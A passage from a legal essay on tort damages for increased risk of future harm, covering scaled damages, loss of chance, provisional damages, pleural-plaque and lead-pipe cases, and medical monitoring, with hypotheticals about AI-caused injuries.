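| 16% | $0 | $16,000 | $84,000 |
| 49% | $0 | $49,000 | $51,000 |
| 51% | $100,000 | $51,000 | $49,000 |
| 99% | $100,000 | $99,000 | $1,000 |

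Scaling removes the jump in damages between a 49% and a 51% chance of harm, but it does not make the injured person whole. Of 100 patients with the lower estimate of Petriello's risk, about eight would develop a blockage. Each of them would have $8,000 toward a $100,000 loss and no right to seek more. The other 92 would keep $8,000 for a blockage they never had. The award would fully protect a patient who could spend it on insurance that paid $100,000 for a blockage, but few insurers would sell that policy for $8,000 to someone who has just lost a foot of intestine.

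When the chance of harm is very low, the award may be too small to be worth pursuing. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100,000 would recover $100, which would pay for a few minutes of an expert's time at most.

The formula also changes which expert disagreements matter. In Jackson's case, the 40 to 60% range would have produced an award of 40 to 60% of the loss, so no single percentage point would have decided the case. In Petriello's case, an estimate of 16% instead of 8% makes no difference under the old rule but doubles the award under the new one. Estimates of rare AI failures can differ by much more than a factor of two. If one expert puts the chance at one in a thousand and another at one in a hundred thousand, the first estimate supports an award a hundred times as large.

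### Likely losses, and the case for a second suit

The two states may treat a likely loss differently. Shea meant scaling to help defendants too. He thought it unfair to charge them for a probable loss as though it were certain, so a defendant should pay 60% of a loss that has a 60% chance of occurring. The Illinois opinion refers to compensation for an injury that is "not reasonably certain to occur." In *Damages for Increased Risk of Future Injury*, Manion, an Illinois law student, took that wording to mean that losses more than 50% likely are still compensated in full. On this reading, an Illinois plaintiff with a 60% chance of a $100,000 loss collects $100,000, and one with a 40% chance collects $40,000.

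If 100 patients each have a 40% chance of a $100,000 loss and another 100 each have a 60% chance, their losses should total about $10 million. Under scaled damages, defendants would pay $4 million to the first group and $6 million to the second. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would also pay $10 million, but all of it would go to the second group. Under Illinois law, as Manion reads it, they would pay $4 million to the first group and $10 million to the second, for a total of $14 million, or 40% more than the harm.

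The reading is open to doubt, since the Illinois Supreme Court also approved the substance of an instruction that multiplies damages by the probability of harm, whether that probability is high or low. But it highlights an advantage of the traditional rule, whose overpayments and underpayments can cancel out when a defendant causes both likely and unlikely losses. A company whose AI products create only small risks has no such mixture, so every error would be in its favor.

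Manion rejected both rules and argued that it would be better to let the patient sue again if the injury occurs. Dillon would then have had the peace of mind of knowing that she could recover in full, and a jury would have had an actual injury to value. Since nobody had put any of her risks above 20%, the second trial would probably never have taken place. Doctors might dislike remaining open to a later suit, but he suspected they might prefer that to paying every patient with a slightly raised risk.

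The main obstacle was the deadline for suing, because Illinois generally barred malpractice suits more than four years after the mistake, although it allowed up to twelve years for suits over defective products. The legislature would have had to extend the malpractice period. The rule against splitting a claim was a smaller problem, because under the Restatement (Second) of Judgments, a judge in the first case can expressly reserve the plaintiff's right to bring a second.

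For Dillon this seems the better remedy, because an infection around a piece of plastic visible on an x-ray would be far easier to trace to its source than Mauro's lung cancer would have been. The argument is weaker when the defendant may be unable to pay later. A scaled award is small, but the plaintiff collects it while the company still has money, which Manville's victims would have had reason to value.

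### Loss of chance and the count of states

Many American courts already award a fraction of full damages in a related kind of case, under the loss-of-chance doctrine. In *Herskovits v. Group Health*, a 1983 decision from Washington State, a late diagnosis cut a lung cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and he died. His family could not show that a prompt diagnosis would probably have saved him, because even then his chance of survival would have been only 39%. The concurring opinion that later courts followed would have given them 14% of full damages, matching the 14-point drop in his chance of survival. Illinois accepted a version of the doctrine in 1997, and its Supreme Court later said in Dillon's case that loss of chance and damages scaled to the chance of future harm had similar foundations.

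In a loss-of-chance case the patient has usually died and the uncertainty is about the cause, whereas in Dillon's case everyone knew who had left the fragment behind and the uncertainty was about what it would do. Simons argues that damages should therefore be calculated differently. If a late diagnosis raises the risk of death from 30% to 45% and the patient is still alive, the negligence has added 15 percentage points of risk, and a scaled award is 15% of the full loss. Once the patient has died, the family knows that he was not among the 55% who would have survived, so the chance that the negligence killed him is 15 out of 45, or one third. On a $1 million loss, the first method gives $150,000 and the second $333,333. Almost all courts use the first method even after a death.

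The American Law Institute addresses the doctrine in section 11 of its new remedies volume. Members discussed a draft in 2023 without voting on it and approved the section in 2024. As Simons describes it, the 2023 version subtracted, as the courts do, but acknowledged the other method as an alternative. A companion draft on medical malpractice treated the lost chance as an injury in itself, which raised the question of whether a patient could sue before knowing how the illness would turn out. The drafters called this question "vexing" and took no position.

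Simons finds that most courts that have considered the question refuse to award damages for a raised risk when the patient has not yet suffered the harm, though a handful allow them. In a 2017 Nebraska case, experts said that a delayed diagnosis had raised a woman's risk of cancer recurrence from 30% to 75%. The cancer had not come back and the state did not recognize loss of chance, so she could recover nothing for the added risk, though a jury could still consider her anxiety. In 1995, a Delaware court allowed damages for a raised risk of recurrence to a man whose missed cancer had already spread, forcing him to have surgery and chemotherapy. It treated the risk as one more item in the damages for those injuries, much as Connecticut had done for Petriello.

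*Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman 2026) cites a 2015 survey by Lauren Guest, David Schap and Thi Tran, which found that 24 states had adopted some version of the loss-of-chance doctrine and 17 had rejected it. Four had deferred the question and five had not faced it. Two of those five have since ruled, and neither adopted the doctrine. North Carolina's highest court left the matter to the legislature, and Hawaii's said that its existing test for causation was sufficient.

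Those figures are a poor guide to what a plaintiff can recover for a future loss. New Jersey is among the 24, yet it refused Mauro any damages for his risk of cancer. Connecticut allows damages for a future risk of 8%, though it is not one of the 24.

Courts have described the split over future losses only roughly. Shea wrote in 1990 that a majority of courts followed the all-or-nothing rule, and the Illinois Supreme Court still called it the majority view in 2002, while noting a trend away from it. Decisions that depart from the rule include those in Connecticut, Illinois and Delaware, one from Oregon in 1973 and one from Kentucky in 1984. The Oregon and Kentucky cases both involved people with fractured skulls who might later develop meningitis, and both courts let the jury consider that possibility.

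It would be hard to count the states that scale damages to the chance of harm, because a state can do so for one kind of injury and make people wait for another. In 1967 a Pennsylvania court allowed damages for a child's 5% chance of epilepsy after a car accident. In 1996 the state's highest court refused damages for the cancer risk of workers whose lung linings had thickened from asbestos, but left them free to sue if they fell ill.

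Pressman would remove much of this variety by awarding partial damages across all of tort law, including cases where the plaintiff now collects in full because causation is more likely than not. In one of his examples, a woman developed pelvic inflammatory disease after using an intrauterine device. The device had raised her risk from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%, too little to prove that it probably caused the disease, so she recovered nothing. The proposal could help people whose injuries an AI product may have caused but who cannot prove that it probably did. However, his argument concerns harm that has already happened, so it does not by itself support damages for people who are only at risk.

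### A present injury, a figure and no stated minimum

Petriello had lost part of her intestine, and Dillon had a piece of plastic in her heart. Connecticut's holding covers a plaintiff who has proved "a present injury which has resulted in an increased risk of future harm," and the Illinois court approved an instruction with the same requirement. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the risk is itself a present injury, because a plaintiff would then need no other injury. Neither court allowed recovery for risk alone, and the Illinois court expressly refused to in *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020), the lead-pipe case.

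The injury does not have to be disabling. Manion noticed that Dillon's fragment resembled the asbestos fibers in the Pennsylvania workers, because in both cases foreign material had lodged in a vital organ and an x-ray could show its effects, but the person was not yet ill. Pennsylvania's courts held that the workers had no injury to compensate, while Illinois's courts let Dillon recover. Code that an AI agent leaves in a water utility's computers is a little like the fragment, since it may do nothing for years and then cause a disaster. But the code is in the utility's computers, not the customers' bodies, so the customers would still have trouble showing that they had been injured.

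Both plaintiffs also had doctors who could quantify the risk. The patient with scarred kidneys could probably do the same, because doctors have followed many people with damaged kidneys and the odds of kidney failure don't depend on whether software chose the dose. The comparison with life tables works well for that patient, but badly for the chance that an AI agent will return to a chemical plant and do damage, because there is no similar record of such cases.

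Neither decision sets a minimum chance of harm for recovery. Shea referred to "substantial risks," which might suggest one, but his holding compensates the plaintiff to the extent that the harm is likely. He did not have to decide whether a "very remote" risk would be enough, because Sullivan's 8 to 16% was in evidence. The Illinois Supreme Court said that a plaintiff must be able to recover for "all demonstrated injuries." It sent Dillon's whole list of risks back for retrial, including those that doctors had put below 5%, without ruling any out as too small. It mentioned the 1985 decision about a 1% chance of losing a foot among the cases it preferred, but did not adopt the figure. Australia's highest court, by comparison, has suggested ignoring chances below about 1%.

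In Connecticut and Illinois, the lower limit therefore comes from the evidence. The jury must have a basis for the probability and may not speculate. Under either decision, a patient with a well-documented 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss could ask for $5,000, while a defendant could challenge a 10% estimate unsupported by data.

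## England, Canada and Australia: small chances, minimum thresholds and second awards

Courts in England, Canada and Australia normally scale damages for an injured person's future losses to the chance that those losses will occur, and apply the 50% line mostly to past events. Australia's highest court adopted this approach in 1990, following a principle that Britain's highest court had stated twenty years earlier. In the same year, Connecticut let Ann Petriello recover for an 8 to 16% risk.

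### Past facts and future chances

The usual starting point is Lord Diplock's speech in *Mallett v McMonagle*, a 1970 decision of the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. He said that judges deciding what happened treat anything more probable than not as certain, but judges estimating what will happen must reflect the chances in the award, "whether they are more or less than even." *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor 2009), a textbook for practicing lawyers, treats past events as a question of causation, where chances "just do not matter," and future events as a question of measuring loss, where chances are "all-important."

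*Davies v Taylor* (1974) applied this to a marriage. A woman had left her husband five weeks before he died in a road accident, and she sued the driver for the financial support she had lost. She would have received it only if she had gone back to him. The trial judge asked whether a reconciliation had been more likely than not, and the House of Lords said this was the wrong question. Lord Reid thought it almost absurd to give a widow with a 40% chance nothing while one with a 60% chance received 60% of the support. The widow still lost, because the evidence showed no more than a speculative chance that she would have returned.

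In *Malec v JC Hutton Pty Ltd* (1990), the High Court of Australia used the same method to decide how far to reduce an award. Malec caught brucellosis, an infection carried by cattle, while working in a meat plant, and then became depressed. A lower court thought his bad back would probably have made him similarly ill anyway, and treated that as certain. The High Court held that the lower court should have reduced his damages only by the probability of that illness, so that he was still compensated for the chance that he would have stayed well.

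In Canada's leading case, *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada treated past and future losses differently. Jon Athey, who had a history of back trouble, was hurt in two car accidents and later herniated a disc in his spine while exercising. The trial judge blamed the accidents for a quarter of the herniation and awarded a quarter of the damages. The Supreme Court awarded the full amount because the herniation had already happened and the accidents had helped cause it. For a future loss, the court would have scaled the damages to the probability of the loss. For example, a 30% chance that an injury will worsen would add 30% of the extra damages.

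### How small a chance can be

Courts in all three countries ignore some chances as too small or too doubtful. English judges call them "speculative" and have avoided setting a minimum percentage. In *Allied Maples v. Simmons & Simmons* (1995), where a law firm's mistake had deprived a company of the opportunity to negotiate better terms, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith said it would not help to define the limits in percentages.

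Three of the five judges in Malec's case would ignore a chance so low as to be speculative, "say less than 1 per cent." The word "say" makes the figure a suggestion, and the other two judges thought it undesirable to use percentages at all.

Canadian courts require a "real and substantial possibility." ABlawg's *Cases Considered* (2008) explains that this test replaces the balance of probabilities for events that have not yet happened. The Ontario Court of Appeal had used a similar test in *Schrump v. Koot* (1977). It told judges to disregard fanciful possibilities that lacked expert or other convincing evidence, and to count substantial ones whatever their percentage chance of occurring.

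The table applies a strict 1% minimum to some possible AI harms. It assumes that each claimant has a present injury and a reliable estimate of the odds, which is generous to the last two claimants.

| Possible loss | Chance | Size of loss | Expected loss | Award with a 1% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure after an AI dosing error | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| A minor later operation | 2% | $10,000 | $200 | $200 |
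| A rare but well-documented complication | 0.5% | $1 million | $5,000 | $0 |
| A grid failure, for one household | 0.01% | $50,000 | $5 | $0 |
| A disaster that ruins a city | 0.9% | $100 billion | $900 million | $0 |

The minimum depends only on the chance of loss, so a claim below it fails however large the loss is. Someone with a 2% chance of losing $10,000 collects $200, while the city collects nothing for an expected loss of $900 million.

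A minimum probability makes sense for ordinary injuries, but neither of the reasons for it justifies refusing damages for a well-measured 0.5% chance of a million-dollar loss. The first reason is that the damages would be too small to be worth suing for, such as $50 for a 0.5% chance of needing a $10,000 operation. This assumes that the loss is modest. The second is that experts can rarely tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.05% one, which assumes that the evidence is poor.

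The result also depends on the period the court considers. A failure with a 0.2% chance of happening each year has about a 2% chance of happening within ten years, so a claimant can clear the 1% minimum by asking the court to consider the whole decade. A longer period helps little with the grid failure, because a chance of one in 10,000 a year takes about a century to add up to 1%.

In England and Canada, the quality of the evidence may matter more than the size of the chance. A court there could accept a 0.5% complication rate taken from thousands of hospital records as a real chance, but reject a 10% chance of an AI disaster as speculation if it rests on one expert's intuition.

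### The right to return for more

A scaled award falls far short of the loss for the person who does suffer it. Petriello would have had at most $16,000 toward a $100,000 blockage. English law partly addresses this problem through provisional damages, which Parliament authorized in 1982 by adding section 32A to what is now the Senior Courts Act 1981. The claimant receives damages now on the assumption that a particular disease or deterioration will not happen, and can return to court for more if it does. Manion wanted a similar arrangement for Diane Dillon.

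Suppose the patient with scarred kidneys sues in England. She has a 10% chance of kidney failure, which would cost her £500,000. A single award would include £50,000 for that risk. A provisional award would include nothing for it, but she could claim the full £500,000 if her kidneys failed.

To get such an order, she must have a personal injury claim and must prove, or the defendant must admit, a chance that the defendant's act will lead to a serious disease or a serious deterioration in her physical or mental condition. In *Willson v Ministry of Defence* (1991), Mr. Justice Scott Baker required the chance to be measurable rather than fanciful, which seems easier to meet than a 1% minimum. He also wanted a clear-cut event that would trigger the right to return to court. Willson had hurt his ankle at work and might develop arthritis, but the judge considered this the ordinary progress of the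 injury and refused the order. Kidney failure is a better candidate if the order ties it to a definite event, such as the start of dialysis, but a slow decline in kidney function would be more like Willson's arthritis.

The claimant must ask for provisional damages in the written claim, and the judge can still refuse. The order has to name the disease or type of deterioration and set a period in which she can apply for further damages, which can last for the rest of her life. She can make only one further application for each condition named. If the condition kills her, a 1996 statute lets her dependants sue even though she has already had a provisional award.

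A provisional order is broader in one respect than the separate-disease rule, because it can cover a severe worsening of the original injury as well as a new illness. In a 2001 asbestos case available on BAILII, the Court of Appeal held that such an order could cover a worker's risk of later developing mesothelioma or lung cancer.

A claimant who returns for a second award must still prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the original wrong caused the deterioration. If her chance of kidney failure was 4% before the dosing error and 10% after it, the error accounts for six of the ten points. She can probably prove cause and collect £500,000, whereas a single award at the first trial would have given her 6% of that, or £30,000. If her earlier chance was 6%, the error accounts for only four of the ten points. With only statistics to rely on, she would probably fail, and would have done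 better with a single award of £20,000 at the first trial.

The other weakness is that she depends on the defendant's future solvency, because section 32A does not make the company set money aside. If there is only a 40% chance that the developer could pay if her kidneys fail, the right to return has an expected value of 0.10 × 0.40 × £500,000, or £20,000, compared with £50,000 in hand from a single award with no background risk. She might reasonably prefer the right to return if a well-insured hospital owed the money, and the cash if a small software company did.

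Provisional damages therefore solve the problem of the small award for someone who is already injured, is at risk of an identifiable medical event and has a defendant that will still exist if the event occurs. They do not help a business that fears a second shutdown, because the section covers only a person's physical or mental condition. They also do not help the families downwind of the chemical plant, who have no injury that would support a first award.

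### Malcolm Gregg's chance of survival

The Commonwealth rule is less favourable to claimants when the defendant's mistake worsened the odds of someone who was already ill. In November 1994, Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor, Scott, a lump under his left arm. Scott told him it was harmless fatty tissue. It was non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months.

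In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords upheld, by three votes to two, the dismissal of a cancer patient's claim over delayed treatment. The medical evidence suggested that 42 of every 100 patients with Gregg's type of cancer would survive for ten years without disease. The Court of Appeal assumed that the delay had cut his own chance from 42% to 25%. He recovered nothing because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. The trial judge added that he would have awarded 20% of the full amount if the law had allowed damages for a lost chance.

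Gregg's first argument resembled Petriello's. He said the delay had physically injured him by letting the tumor spread, and that his reduced chance of survival was a future consequence of that injury. Lord Hoffmann answered that courts value future chances only when the later loss would be attributable to the defendant. When a broken joint becomes arthritic, the cause is usually undisputed, but if Gregg died early, the more likely cause would be the cancer he already had. On the Court of Appeal's figures, the delay had raised his chance of dying within ten years from 58% to 75%, so it accounted for 17 of the 75 percentage points, or about 23% of the risk.

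His second argument was that the lost chance was itself a form of damage. Hoffmann thought Parliament should decide whether to make such a large change, given the consequences for insurers and the health service. Baroness Hale worried about the effect on ordinary cases. A claimant whose doctor probably caused him to lose a leg now gets full damages, say £100,000. If courts compensated only for chances, he would get £90,000 for losing a 90% chance of keeping the leg and £20,000 for losing a 20% chance. If claimants could choose between the two approaches, defendants would almost always pay something.

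Lord Nicholls, dissenting, pointed out that a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40% can win damages, while one whose chance falls from 40% to zero cannot. Under that rule, a doctor's duty would be empty in the cases with the poorest prospects. English courts already compensated clients whose lawyers had missed a deadline, by multiplying the value of the lost lawsuit by its chance of success, and Nicholls could not see why the law should protect health less than money. He noted that nobody knew how Gregg would have responded to prompt treatment because Scott's negligence had prevented anyone from finding out.

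Lord Hope, the other dissenter, accepted the argument based on the tumor's spread. He compared Gregg's prospects of survival to an accident victim's career prospects, which courts value without requiring proof that the career would have succeeded. One court had put an injured kick-boxer's chances of reaching various stages of fame at between 20% and 80%.

The dissents are more persuasive on incentives. Hale replied that professional duty motivates doctors more than lawsuits do, but that argument is stronger for a family doctor than for a company that sells diagnostic software to thousands of clinics. Her point about ordinary claims is harder to answer, because Nicholls never fully explained why a patient with a 60% chance should keep full damages if a patient with a 40% chance gets a share.

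Neither dissenter would have awarded damages for risk alone. Nicholls confined his approach to patients who were already ill and whose doctors had a duty to treat that illness, and excluded people who had only been exposed to a dangerous substance. He also required the patient to have had a reasonable prospect of recovery to begin with, and gave one in three or one in four as examples. Hope would have dismissed a claim for a disease the claimant did not yet have unless the claimant could prove he would probably get it. Under their approach, a patient could recover damages if an AI system missed a tumor on a scan, but the chemical plant's neighbors could not.

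By 2005, Gregg's survival had also undermined the figures. He was still alive some nine years after starting treatment and had not relapsed since 1998. Lord Phillips, in the majority, thought the lawyers and the Court of Appeal had misread the statistics. The 25% was estimated at the trial in 2001, after Gregg had relapsed, and no witness had said the delay explained the whole drop from 42%. Phillips suspected the delay had made the cure more painful without preventing it. If the judge had made his 20% award in 2001, some of the money would have been for an early death that looked unlikely four years later.

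Phillips took this as a reason not to award damages for a lost chance while the outcome was still unknown, but he left open whether such damages might be suitable after the harm had occurred. The odds in Gregg's case came from the records of real cancer patients and, on Phillips's reading, still misled the Court of Appeal. Odds for a kind of AI failure that has never happened would be much easier to get wrong.

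Khoury (2014) records that Canada's highest court, in a case from Quebec, and Australia's, in 2010, also refused damages for the lost chance of a better medical outcome. Many American states are more generous on this point than England, Canada and Australia, even though they are stricter about future losses.

### Harmless marks on the lungs

The second limit is the need for a present injury. In 2007 the House of Lords decided four test cases, usually known as *Rothwell*, brought by men whose employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. The men had pleural plaques, which are patches of thickened membrane around the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into cancer, but they show that asbestos has entered the body. The men worried about what else the asbestos might do to them.

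According to *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited*, a guide to the ruling by the law firm Pinsent Masons, people with plaques had been winning final awards of £12,500 to £20,000, or provisional damages, for about twenty years. The Lords ended these awards. Hoffmann reasoned that the plaques were harmless, and that neither the risk of a future disease nor anxiety about it counts as damage by itself. A court can include both in an award if the claimant also has a compensable injury, but these men had none. In *Johnston v NEI*, an email written on the day of the ruling, Robert Stevens (2007) summarised the result as meaning that a claimant cannot combine several harms that the law does not compensate into one that it does.

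One of the men had become clinically depressed about his risk. Depression is an injury in English law, but he lost too, because his employer could not have foreseen that a person of ordinary resilience would react that way.

The decision also ruled out provisional damages, since a claimant can return for a second award only if the first claim was valid. Roger Mauro, whose lungs also worked normally, might well have won nothing in England after 2007 until he became ill. He could then have sued for the illness, but without the earlier award for check-ups that he received in New Jersey.

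The ruling was unpopular enough in Scotland that its parliament passed a law in 2009 making plaques a compensable injury. Insurers challenged the law and lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2011. In 2018 the same court allowed claims by workers whose employer had exposed them to platinum salts. They had no symptoms, but their bodies had become sensitized, so further exposure could set off an allergic reaction. Unlike the men with plaques, they were already worse off, because they could no longer do the same work.

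If an AI-controlled insulin pump has a dangerous fault but has worked properly so far, the patient has not suffered even a harmless bodily change. Surgery to replace the pump will cause her pain and expense, and she may be able to claim for those. Under *Rothwell*, she cannot recover damages for the risk she faced while the pump was still working, whether the chance of a fatal dose was one in a million or one in three.

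## Berry v. City of Chicago: added risk without a present injury

In 2002 the Illinois Supreme Court let Diane Dillon seek damages for risks that some of her doctors put below 5%. In *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020), it refused to let residents with lead pipes seek the cost of blood tests. The House of Lords had made much the same distinction in the case of the men with pleural plaques.

### Lead pipes and a trust fund for blood tests

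When Chicago began modernizing its water system in 2008, about 80% of the lines connecting homes to the mains were lead. The city treats its water with a chemical that coats the inside of these pipes. Street work can dislodge the coating, and so can the rush of water when a crew turns the supply back on. Joining a new copper pipe to an old lead one also speeds up corrosion. The city replaced more than 900 miles of mains. For the first five years, it told residents that their water might be shut off but didn't mention lead.

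City workers changed the water meter at Gordon Berry's house in 2009. In January 2016, a routine check-up found raised lead levels in the blood of his two-year-old granddaughter, who lived with him. City tests that year measured up to 30.8 parts per billion of lead in his tap water, about twice the level at which the federal government recommends action. Berry and another resident, Ilya Peysin, sued on behalf of everyone living where the city had replaced mains or meters since 2008, seeking a trust fund to pay for medical tests. The granddaughter had moved out by then, and neither man claimed that anyone still in his household was ill.

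An appeals court found, by two votes to one, that drinking contaminated water was a sufficient injury. The Illinois Supreme Court read the complaint as alleging only that the class members shared a higher chance of exposure, since nobody had alleged that every resident in the class had lead in their water, let alone had drunk it. The claim was this limited partly because the residents sued as a group. A child with lead in her blood might have had a better case on her own, but the court did not have to decide that.

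The court relied on its 2008 decision in *Williams v. Manchester*. A pregnant woman had broken her hip and pelvis in a car accident. Surgery would have endangered the fetus, delay might have left her permanently disabled, and her doctors told her that the hospital's x-rays could also harm the fetus later. She ended the pregnancy and sued for the fetus's wrongful death. That claim required an injury to the fetus. The accident had not hurt it, and the court held that the added risk from the x-rays was not in itself an injury. It described added risk as "an element of damages that can be recovered for a present injury."

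The court could rule for Dillon and against Berry without contradicting itself because it first looks for an injury, and considers how much the defendant owes only if it finds one. Dillon had nine centimeters of plastic in her heart, so the court could go on to award damages for even a small risk of future harm.

In Illinois, a plaintiff with a small present injury can recover damages scaled to the risk of future harm, but a plaintiff with only the risk cannot, however large it is. Suppose an AI system that controls the valves in a chemical plant releases a gas, and two workers breathe it. One has slight scarring of the lungs, which gives him a 2% chance of a disease that would cost him $1 million. The other has no scarring but has a 30% chance of a cancer that would cost him the same amount. The first worker can claim for the scarring plus $20,000 for the risk. The second has an expected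 loss of $300,000 but no claim unless he develops the cancer.

The court defended this by pointing out that almost anything people do creates some risk for others, and that tort law exists mainly to compensate for harm, not to deter risk. The first point is weaker than it seems, because negligence law already excludes the ordinary risks of living near other people, and Berry would still have had to prove that the city was careless. The court's practical worries about trivial and unlimited claims are more convincing, since a visible injury at least shows that the danger reached this plaintiff, even though it is a poor guide to how much danger he is in.

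Berry and Peysin had conceded that added risk alone could not support damages, but argued that needing a blood test was different. The court reasoned that the added risk was the only reason anyone needed the test, so it treated the two claims as one. But a parent who pays for a test has certainly lost that money, whatever the result.

The residents also sought the cost of new pipes under a clause of the Illinois constitution that requires compensation when the government damages private property. Berry had been quoted $14,000 to $19,000 for the replacement. The court rejected this claim too, because "dangerousness" cannot be measured objectively and no one had alleged that a house had lost value. But it accepted that a danger can count as damage to property if it lowers the property's market price. Homeowners near a hazardous site might therefore do better with evidence of lost value than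 with evidence of toxicity, at least against a government.

### Paying for the tests instead of the risk

Other courts have been more willing to separate the cost of tests from the value of the risk. In a claim for medical monitoring, the plaintiff seeks the cost of tests that may catch a disease early, so the jury does not have to put a price on the disease. In the D.C. Circuit's classic example from 1984, a motorbike knocks down a pedestrian, who lands on his head. The hospital runs expensive tests and finds nothing wrong. Although the pedestrian has no significant injury, it seems fair that the rider should pay for the tests.

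The 1984 case concerned children who had survived a plane crash. *Amici Curiae Brief of Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) points out that they already had a neurological disorder. Over the next thirteen years, the highest courts of New Jersey, Utah, California and Pennsylvania nevertheless drew on the case's reasoning to allow monitoring for people with no symptoms.

The US Supreme Court ruled the other way in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley was a pipefitter who worked for three years in the steam tunnels of New York's Grand Central Terminal, where asbestos insulation covered him in dust for about an hour a day. He was healthy, but one of his experts estimated his added risk of dying from an asbestos disease at 1 to 5%, and another at 1 to 3%. He sought money for his distress and for regular check-ups under a federal law that lets railroad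 workers sue their employers.

By seven votes to two, the justices refused to let Buckley recover a lump sum for the check-ups. They worried that tens of millions of Americans had been exposed to something harmful enough to justify tests, and that many less serious claims would use up money needed for the sick. Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200 before any discount for early payment. People injured by asbestos were settling with one group of manufacturers for an average of about $12,500.

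His tests were also expensive compared with his risk, so monitoring is not always cheaper than paying damages scaled to the risk. If his death would have caused a $1 million loss, scaled damages for a 1 to 5% chance of it would have been $10,000 to $50,000.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had written the opinion in Blannie Wilson's favor fifteen years earlier, dissented on this point. She would have allowed the claim, and she read the majority opinion as still allowing payments through a supervised fund instead of a lump sum.

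The decision bound only courts applying that federal law, but most state supreme courts that have faced the question since then have agreed with it. Behrens and Appel (2023), in *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring*, describe a typical 2023 case from the defense side. People living near a factory said that it had contaminated their water and soil with PFOA, an industrial chemical, and they wanted tests for kidney cancer, thyroid disease and several other conditions. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that "an increased risk of harm is not an injury." The residents also argued that the money they would have to spend on tests was itself a loss, but the court rejected that argument too, as Inside Class Actions' *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims* (2023) explains. Under that reasoning, the D.C. Circuit's pedestrian could not recover the amount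 of his bill if he really had no injury.

### The American Law Institute's rule

In 2023, members of the American Law Institute considered a draft rule that takes the opposite side. It makes a defendant pay for medical monitoring "even absent manifestation of present bodily harm" if the plaintiff meets five requirements. Schwartz and Appel, who oppose the rule, reprint it in full. If an AI system gave thousands of hospital patients too much of a drug that can damage the kidneys, patients whose kidneys still work normally could recover the cost of monitoring under this rule if they met those requirements.

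First, the defendant must have exposed the patients to a significantly increased risk of serious bodily harm. Kidney failure is serious, but the drafters say male pattern baldness is not. They set no minimum percentage. Doubling or tripling a risk may be insignificant if the resulting risk is still minuscule, but in one of their illustrations a chemical raises someone's chance of cancer from 0.8% to 2%, which they consider well above the threshold.

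Second, the defendant must have acted wrongfully, and that wrong must be the reason the patients need the tests. A hospital that took reasonable care in choosing and checking the software might therefore avoid liability.

The other three requirements concern the tests. There must be a testing program that lets doctors find and treat the disease sooner, and earlier treatment must do some good. The program must differ from what doctors would recommend anyway, so a diabetic patient who already has yearly kidney tests could claim only for extra ones. Under generally accepted medical practice, the program must also be reasonably necessary to prevent or limit the harm. Kidney tests would probably satisfy all three requirements, because they are routine and doctors can often slow the decline.

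The drafters added that a plaintiff does not need to have been exposed to a toxic substance. They also want courts to put the money into a supervised fund except in unusual cases, so that defendants pay only for tests patients actually receive.

The American Law Institute's members argued over the rule at two annual meetings. In 2023, according to the Institute, they defeated a motion to require a present physical injury but ran out of time to vote on the rule itself. The drafters then revised the wording, but in Schwartz and Appel's view changed little of substance. In 2024 another attempt to replace the rule failed (American Law Institute, *ALI Reporter*, 2024), and the members approved the draft containing it. They gave final approval to the whole volume in 2025 and approved the separate remedies volume a year later.

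### Whether monitoring claims would get out of hand

Schwartz and Appel, lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, think courts should not follow the rule. Appel also worked on the Chamber of Commerce brief. Their main objection is the number of possible plaintiffs. About 73 million Americans live within three miles of a Superfund site, a polluted place on the federal government's clean-up list. West Virginia allowed monitoring claims without injury in 1999, and thousands of people sued. In one case the state's highest court upheld a $130 million award for about 8,500 people, or roughly $15,000 each. Louisiana's highest court allowed such claims in 1998, and the legislature quickly abolished them.

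They also doubt that judges can run a testing program. Someone has to decide which tests to use, who qualifies, and how to handle false alarms. If a court awards cash instead, healthy people may spend it on something other than testing.

The drafters tried to address the danger to a defendant's solvency by suggesting that a court might excuse a defendant who shows that paying for tests would leave too little money for the people who later fall ill. Schwartz and Appel object that no court had adopted such a defense and that it gives the strongest excuse to whoever endangers the most people. The second objection would matter a great deal for AI, since one faulty model can reach millions of users at once.

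In *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring*, Geistfeld (2024) replies that paying for tests can reduce what a defendant owes. An injured person cannot recover for harm that he could reasonably have avoided, and the defendant normally pays the reasonable cost of avoiding it. A test that is worth its price should reduce the expected cost of illness by more than the test costs. Geistfeld also sees no reason to give someone who is already ill priority over someone who will become ill later. He would deduct from the damages whatever health insurance pays. He concludes that the states allowing these claims have not faced a flood of lawsuits.

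That last claim is hard to accept without qualification, because thousands of people did sue in West Virginia. The cases became less attractive, though, once the state's highest court ruled out punitive damages for medical monitoring.

His economic argument depends on the tests being good value, which the drafters' own illustration does not guarantee. If an exposure raises the chance of cancer from 0.8% to 2% for 1,000 people, it will cause about 12 extra cancers. Testing them all at $200 a year each for 20 years would cost $4 million, or about $333,000 for each extra cancer. Early detection might easily be worth that if doctors can cure the cancer when they find it in time. If they cannot, the tests provide very little benefit, and the third requirement should defeat the claim.

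### Counting the states

Counts differ on how many states allow monitoring without a present injury. The Institute's 2024 table lists 16 states and the District of Columbia as at least appearing to allow it and 19 states as refusing or appearing to refuse. Two members who opposed the rule counted 14 jurisdictions for it and 28 against. The Institute lists Massachusetts, Minnesota and New York as allowing monitoring, while the opponents list them as refusing it, because the Institute counts a state as allowing monitoring if a plaintiff can succeed by showing changes too small to cause symptoms, such as damage to cells. Bexis (2023), a defense lawyer's survey of all fifty states, reports that Arizona allows monitoring only as damages for nuisance.

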